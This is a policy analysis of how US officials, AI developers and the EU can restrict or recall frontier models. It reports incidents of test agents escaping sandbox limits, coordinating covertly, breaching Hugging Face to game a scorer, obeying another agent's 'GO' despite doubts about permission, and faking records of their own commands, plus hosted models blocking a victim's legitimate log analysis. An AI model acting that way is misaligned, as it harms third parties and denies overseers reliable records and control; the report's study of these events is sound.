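The legal basis followed in March, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under Section 3252 of military procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). According to the legal site Lawfare, FASCSA could reach all federal contracts. A designation lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts and forbid its contractors to use that supplier's products in their work for the department. For example, a firm that writes software for the Air Force could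 not use Claude on that job.

The designation restricts the Pentagon's suppliers but leaves Anthropic free to sell Claude to everyone else, so the government can refuse the product while the model keeps running for the public. The effect on contractors also depends on the terms of their contracts. Mayer Brown (2026) advised them in March to check for supply-chain clauses and to expect instructions from government customers and from the larger contractors they worked for.

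The US government cannot easily threaten to stop using Anthropic's models, because it depends on them. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still removing Claude in late September, seven months after the order to do so "immediately". Lawsuits explain little of that delay, because the FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout. In June, other federal agencies were among the trusted partners that regained access to Mythos 5.

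### The Defense Production Act

The administration had first threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but Lawfare reports that it had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday in favour of the designation and the ban. The act, passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities.

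For Anthropic, this could have meant an order to supply Claude on the military's terms. The act can make a company sell an existing product to the government first, but it is doubtful whether it could make the company rebuild that product without its restrictions. The two threats also contradicted each other, since it is hard to argue that Claude was both so essential that the government had to compel its supply and so risky that the government had to exclude it.

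The act is poorly suited to stopping a model, because Congress wrote it to get things made. An administration might argue that the power to allocate services covers moving computing capacity away from a dangerous system, but that reading would be new. The act's power to demand information from industry is more useful. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Such reports would give officials some of the evidence they need before a stop, but not the authority to order one.

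### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because each statute has its own route to judicial review. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation in March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's directives. In August she ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. She wrote that officials wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

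The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

The Pentagon's argument was about reliability. Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared the company might alter the model to block tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract. He had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the definition of a supply-chain risk depended on what a company does, not why. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the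 technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

Anthropic replied that the law required a finding of malice, which Hegseth had not made, and that he had less drastic options. It also argued that the government had punished it for its opinions and bypassed the normal process for cancelling a contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, agreed with Anthropic's reading of the statute. She wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk that allows the government to blacklist a contractor.

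Judging by HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the evidence for the majority's view looks thin, though the law firm's account is sympathetic to Anthropic. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could, after deployment, manipulate ClaudeGov, the version it sells to the government. The court relied instead on Anthropic's having trained the model, its theoretical ability to send updates, and past refusals that it had since resolved.

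A military buyer has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse an order during an operation, but it can do so by buying a different one. Extending the ban to every contractor's military work needs a stronger justification, and Henderson's reading of the law seems better when a supplier has announced its limits in advance.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the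 executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A customer who wanted fewer limits

A large customer like the US government can use its buying power to require tests and safeguards as a condition of sale, but it can also use that power to press for safeguards to be removed. In this dispute, the government wanted safeguards removed, and the private company defended them.

The majority also treated Anthropic's continuing influence over its model as a risk to the buyer. But a developer needs that influence to repair or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. If the military insisted on a copy that nobody else could alter, only the military could stop that copy.

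OpenAI signed a contract for work on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, so the Pentagon did not have to wait for Anthropic to change its mind. Anthropic did not change its position either. Losing the Pentagon as a customer hurts, but a frontier developer with so much private funding can evidently survive it.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was more accommodating in June, when the government asked it to delay a product. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the request of federal officials. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American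 AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Gold (*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, 2026) that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos.

In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* takes this as a sign that the review was not fully voluntary. OpenAI had already briefed senior officials on its plans, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still called Altman to warn him against going ahead without more agencies' agreement.

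The preview opened on 26 June to around twenty companies. OpenAI publicly described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds milder than approval. Altman's memo is better evidence because he was explaining the arrangement to his own staff and had less reason to soften it. OpenAI also complained publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

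Officials cleared the model for general release on 8 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had run more tests, and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI had pointed out in June that nobody had finalised the standards for releasing such a model, so it could not know in advance what requirements GPT-5.6 would have to meet.

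CAISI could test the model under its voluntary agreement with OpenAI. The other leading American developers also have such agreements, which give officials access to a model before release but no right to veto the release. *Check before launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory testing. It objects that developers can withdraw from the voluntary agreements at any time and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic work.

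In early June, OpenAI called for compulsory testing by CAISI. The call may have been sincere, but The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

### What Executive Order 14409 authorises

Trump had signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June, three weeks before the request to OpenAI. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified set of tests. Officials had sixty days to design a voluntary framework with the developers, covering three things:

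- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
- It can give officials access for up to thirty days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
- It can work with officials to choose those partners.

The thirty days are therefore counted back from the first release to outside partners, not from the public launch as some news reports implied. This framework did not exist when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, and officials were improvising an early version of it.

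The order provides for testing and consultation but sets no consequence for a model that does badly, and it gives officials no new power over a model already in use. Under section 3(c), the framework also cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence or approval before release.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government has created such a licence anyway. He says the June export controls on Anthropic, imposed ten days after the order, served as a threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI understood it. He calls those controls a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). He also worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other.

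The contradiction is weaker in law than Conner suggests. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from using that part of the order to create a licence, and another clause preserves departments' existing statutory powers. Commerce could therefore send its letter to Anthropic under export law without breaching the order. This also means section 3(c) offers developers little protection, and the order states that it gives nobody a right to sue the government.

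Conner is more persuasive about secrecy. The administration finished the framework in early August, when it met the leading AI companies at the White House, and kept it private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller developers were unhappy about this. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing its own rules. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Without access to the framework, outsiders can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker.

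"De facto licensing" fairly describes how GPT-5.6 was launched, but the arrangement lacks much of what makes a licence useful for safety. An aviation regulator can revoke an airworthiness certificate if an aircraft later proves defective. OpenAI received only informal clearance, so officials would have nothing to revoke if GPT-5.6 became dangerous in August. They would have to make another request to OpenAI or find a statute that allowed them to intervene.

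### The White House accord of 29 September

The third attempt covered models in use as well as new ones. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the one-page accord, in which each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems. An outside auditor checks independently, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

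The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) quotes his praise for "tremendous self-policing". Many companies have not signed it, including every Chinese developer, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, whose servers run other companies' models.

Outside auditors could still be a real improvement, because they might learn about a fault that the company would otherwise keep to itself. But an auditor under this accord reports to the company's board, which decides what to do, so nobody outside the company gains the power to halt a model.

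Progress since then has mostly consisted of setting dates. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due within 120 days, by early February 2027. Members of the force met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House said the signatories had agreed to do. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim" to have held the first review by its board committee. None of these deadlines had passed when they met, so compliance could not yet be assessed.

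The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, may obtain more information than the accord does. It has opened an investigation into several AI companies under existing law, and Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives. Companies cannot lawfully ignore such demands, though they can delay a voluntary audit.

### Whether a company could refuse in an emergency

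Pressure worked on OpenAI because the officials asked for little and could offer something in return. The model was not yet on sale, so the delay cut off no existing customers, and Altman told staff that cooperating was the fastest way to a wide release. OpenAI had also just seen a government order force a rival to withdraw its best models. Anthropic resisted in February, when the Pentagon wanted it to give up limits it considered important. In June it refused a demand by telephone to withdraw Fable 5 and complied only with the written order.

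An emergency after deployment would look more like Anthropic's situation than OpenAI's. Officials would be asking a company to switch off, perhaps within hours, a product that customers were paying for and relying on, and the company might sincerely disagree. The government could cancel its contracts, but this would stop only its own use of the model, and the Pentagon's experience suggests even this could take months. The accord would not help either, because it leaves the decision with the company.

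Many companies would probably agree to a short pause if officials showed them good evidence, since no developer wants to be responsible for a disaster. Officials would need a credible threat of legal action against a company that refused. The June export letter is the obvious model, but no court has decided whether it was lawful, and a company could challenge it.

The government's purchasing power could shut a model down in one way, by forcing cloud companies to drop the developer. In February, Hegseth announced a ban on military suppliers doing any business with Anthropic, and those suppliers include the cloud companies whose servers run Claude. If the ban had applied as he worded it, Amazon would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost much of the computing capacity it needs to serve the public. Lawfare concluded at the time that Hegseth had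 exceeded his statutory authority, and Judge Lin blocked the directive within a month. The FASCSA designation that survived in Washington covers only work for the Pentagon, so Amazon can keep hosting Claude for everyone else.

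## The breach at Hugging Face and the pauses by AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts many of the world's open-weight models and datasets. Hugging Face ended the intrusion with its own defences and without a government order. It did not know whose agents they were, and OpenAI did not realise they were its own until four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Over the next two months, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work. These episodes are evidence of how developers behave when they alone decide whether to stop.

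### The warnings before the attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test to see the models' full ability, and tried to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

Agents had been bypassing both restrictions since May. OpenAI lists the warning signs in its technical report of 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's internal network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it.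 Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

On 27 June OpenAI had everything it needed to stop the run, including evidence that something was wrong, but its staff decided that stopping was unnecessary. Part of the problem was that different people held different pieces of the evidence. The managers who handled the July crash did not grasp the importance of the message board that colleagues had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, describing several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

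Under new rules in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within thirty minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

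OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

### How Hugging Face stopped the intrusion

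The main attack ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and that a pattern across several alerts exposed the intruder. Staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. According to the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

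Hugging Face needed nobody's permission for any of this because the servers were its own. It could shut the agents out but could not stop them, because they were running on OpenAI's machines. After the attack, some of them turned back to OpenAI's internal network, where they remained active until 19 July. Hugging Face could not ask the developer to switch them off either, because it did not know who the developer was. In its disclosure of 16 July, it considered two possibilities, a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model with none.

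Hugging Face first tried to analyse its records of the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Safeguards meant to hinder attackers had slowed the victim's investigation, and the model that helped was of a type that nobody can recall after release. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models.

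### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a worried customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. The link emerged through a separate alarm at 12.03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17.37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

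On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and that OpenAI's systems appeared in its records. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility the next day and credited Hugging Face's staff and defensive agents with stopping the activity on their servers.

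Shutting down the main model took much longer than stopping the test. By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported that all work using that family of research models was shut down, and the company had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down a saved version it had overlooked. OpenAI had never released the model and controlled the servers it ran on, yet it needed ten days from the first alert to find every running version.

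### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

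Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the work, but they believed the automatic scorer would check their methods and fail them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check their methods, so the attack gained them nothing.

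Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. Others refused to take part. One agent stopped because it doubted it had permission, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Training a model to refuse such instructions helps, but a few refusals do not stop the rest when hundreds of copies work together.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command. These were small, easily spotted trials, and the investigators saw no successful change to the original transcripts. But companies rely on such records to decide whether to stop an agent, so an agent that could reliably alter them would be much harder to stop in time.

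Hugging Face removed the agents' access, but the attack may already have been losing strength. According to the report, many of the agents' runs cut off early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and activity on the board fell sharply towards the end of the next day.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information. Wijk and colleagues say they removed nothing important without saying so, but admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. Their account of the agents' behaviour still looks reliable, because they had about 1,300 transcripts to check it against.

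The review's scope is a bigger limitation. OpenAI asked for a review of only the days around the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its investigation, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title as the full report. So nobody outside the company has examined why its staff let the run continue on 27 June.

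### What carries over from a test to a product

The breach happened during an internal test, not a commercial deployment. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model family that officials had cleared for general release that week, accounted for about 5% of the activity, but it ran without the protections that customers get. OpenAI later found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT can make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. This is the company's own measurement, but the breach is still poor evidence that an ordinary ChatGPT session would do the same.

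An organisation attacked by a commercial agent could also block it without learning where it came from, and the agent could move on to another target. Tracing it might be harder, because a paying customer would stand between the victim and the developer. The developer would also have more to lose by shutting the agent down, because doing so could cut off customers. OpenAI took more than five hours after the alert to switch off ExploitGym, even though no customers would be cut off.

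Hugging Face noticed the intruder, but the Australian government learned only months afterwards, from the company responsible, that an AI system had accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Strong legal powers would not have helped at the time, because officials did not know about the access. A duty on companies to tell victims promptly would have been more useful to officials than a power to order a shutdown.

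### The measures open to a developer

A developer that finds a problem after releasing a model has many options short of withdrawing it. The standard list is in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The paper takes its approach from cybersecurity, where companies plan their response to an incident in advance, and sorts the measures into five groups.

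| Type of measure | What the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular users, or admit only approved ones | Mythos 5 returning first to trusted partners |
| Limits on frequency | Cap requests per hour, users or connected applications | A lower hourly cap to slow down agents that run unattended |
| Limits on abilities | Filter dangerous answers, or stop customers retraining the model | The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 |
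| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as a browser | Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous weapons |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026 |

The milder measures matter because a full shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model. A company that can limit this disruption is more likely to act early, on incomplete evidence. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to reserve the right to restrict a model in their customer contracts, to decide beforehand who gives the order to restrict it, and to arrange alternatives to the model for customers such as emergency services.

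All this assumes that the developer still controls access, and the paper describes its restrictions as largely unenforceable for open-weight models. In one of its scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to find ways around the safeguards of a more capable hosted model faster than its developer can block them. The developer has to withdraw the hosted model from everyone, while the leaked model stays in circulation.

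The simplest real case with a deployed product is OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o to an earlier version in April 2025. OpenAI had updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update was fully released on Friday 25 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night as a quick remedy, began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later. Some expert testers had sensed before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its measurements and user trials looked good.

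OpenAI could act within days because it had an acceptable older version ready, so customers lost almost nothing. Microsoft had earlier pulled its chatbot Tay after sixteen hours, and Meta had pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Customers lost almost nothing in those cases either, because other businesses had not yet come to depend on the models. O'Brien and colleagues, who mention both withdrawals, worry that companies will hesitate more once a model is built into thousands of products.

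### How long the pauses lasted

In its first pause after the breach, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to Rewrite Its Safety Rules Post-Hugging Face*. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards success. During the pause, OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work and continued smaller training runs to check its safeguards. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

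The September pause was wider. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the decision to earlier incidents over the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI gave no date for restarting. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which OpenAI itself will judge.

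On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is better evidence of restraint than a training pause, because OpenAI gave up a product launch. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since an agent that exceeds its permissions is a bad product and the company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

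Anthropic had its own reasons to pause. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April. *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes how Anthropic halted cyber tests that involved outside parties and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. This pause was narrower than either of OpenAI's because it covered only the riskier environments.

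Of these decisions, only the GPT-4o rollback withdrew a product that customers were already using. The others covered training, testing or a model that was not yet on sale. They show that a developer will accept delay after a bad incident, but they provide little evidence about whether it would switch off its best-selling model.

### The incentives to stop and to carry on

Revenue probably explains much of this pattern. A training pause postpones future sales, whereas withdrawing a popular model cuts off current ones and sends customers to competitors. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, or more than $100 million a day. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues identified lost revenue, reputational damage and the risk of lawsuits as obstacles to withdrawing a model, and suggested that regulators or industry standards might have to counter them.

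A company planning to sell shares has to avoid a disaster, but it also needs to show investors growth and a steady supply of new models. Anthropic faced both pressures as it prepared its share sale. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The report came one day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so a pause evidently does not have to stop a company from seeking new investment.

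Liability should make companies more careful, but so far it has been uncertain. A criminal case against OpenAI would be hard to bring, because American computer crime law depends on intent and no employee told the agents to attack. Civil claims are more promising, and California has since sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents. Without such claims, the developer benefits from an aggressive test while the victim pays for the clean-up, so the developer has too little reason to stop early. Liability can also discourage openness, because a detailed public report on an incident gives plaintiffs much of what they need to sue.

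Competition had already led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, had committed it to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic said that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do useful safety research. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

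This is a serious argument about training, because one company pausing alone does not make a rival's next model safer. It is much weaker for a model already in use, because withdrawing a product that is harming people ends that harm, whatever competitors do. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Still, Anthropic paused its riskier training in August without the old promise, so a policy's wording is an imperfect guide to what a company will do after a frightening incident.

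If every leading developer slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. Perez describes two appeals for this. In July, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to pace the automated development of AI. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that developers coordinate checks on their models' abilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators. These proposals deal with how fast companies develop new models, and Perez objects that they do not settle who may stop a system already running. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June could have questioned the decision to let the test continue, but would have needed further authority to overrule it.

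## The European Union's power to restrict or recall a model

In the EU, a public body has legal power over a general-purpose model even if the developer objects, unlike an outside evaluator at OpenAI, who would have no authority to overrule the company. The power comes from the AI Act, an EU law that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the products that companies build with models.

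The Act also applies to American developers. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. Article 54 normally requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, whom the Commission can contact.

### When a model poses systemic risk

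The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

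Since this would be hard to apply to a new model, Article 51 adds a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Frontier models in 2026 almost certainly exceed that. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users.

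The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to measure but only a rough guide to its danger, because a model trained with less computing can still be very good at breaking into networks. The power to designate smaller models addresses this if someone notices such a model in time.

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and to reduce any risks found. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release, so the Commission cannot withdraw approval the way an aviation regulator can withdraw an aircraft's certificate.

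### From an alert to a recall

Articles 90 to 93 set out four steps for the Commission, some of which it can skip. A 2026 procedural regulation added an emergency order.

| Step | When it is available | Must the developer comply? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks a model meets the test for systemic risk | The alert asks nothing of the developer | None |
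| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission wants to check compliance | Yes, on pain of a fine | The Commission sets one in each request |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information was insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Yes, on pain of a fine | The Commission sets one in each decision |
| Request to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | The Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate" | Yes, on pain of a fine | The Act sets none |
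| Emergency order (2026 procedural regulation) | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | Yes, though the penalty for refusing is unclear | No maximum duration |

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Its alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission can choose not to follow up on an alert, and it can also open an inquiry without one.

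The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request for information to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the developer must supply, and the deadline. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which in practice gives the company a chance to settle the matter informally.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that, to evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to its weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would let it watch the tests. It may appoint outside experts after checking their contracts and other ties with the developer over at least the previous year. The testing bodies in London and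 Washington need developers' consent for comparable access.

In the final step, the European Commission "may request" under *Article 93* that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer is not free to decline, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine it for failing to comply. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can accept the offer and make it binding.

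Read literally, Article 93 also allows the Commission to request a recall without first evaluating the model. The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not include this condition. A court would still expect the measure to be proportionate, which the Commission would find difficult to show without an evaluation.

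Article 94 gives developers the protections of the EU's general law on product safety checks, which allows a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority takes a measure against it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. Developers can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

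### The emergency route

An AI agent that can break into a network over a weekend could do harm during the ten working days allowed for a developer's reply. If the matter is urgent, the product safety law lets an authority act first and hear the company afterwards. The Commission could use this exception to request a recall under Article 93 without waiting for the reply.

Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation of July 2026 lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must find an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must suggest at first sight that the developer has broken the law. If it already had that evidence, the Commission could act on the first day of a crisis.

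The requirement for an apparent breach could be an obstacle if a developer followed every rule but released a model that turned out to be dangerous in a way nobody predicted. The Commission would probably argue that the developer had failed to assess or reduce the risk as Article 55 requires, but it would need to show this while the facts were still emerging. By contrast, the US aviation regulator only had to find an emergency to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

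The legal basis is also open to challenge. The AI Act lets the Commission adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that the power to order a product off the market is new, and that only the EU's legislature can create it. The Act's list of punishable conduct refers to requests under Article 93 but not to interim orders. The Commission could reply that urgent measures are a normal part of enforcement, and that a developer that ignored one would usually be breaching another duty too. No court has ruled on the question.

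In an emergency, the safest course would be to issue the interim order together with an urgent request under Article 93, because refusing the request clearly exposes the developer to a fine.

### The size of the fine

The maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026, the maximum would be $1.41 billion. Annualised revenue projects a short period's sales over a whole year. A real fine would depend on the turnover in the company's accounts, which would be lower because the company is growing so fast.

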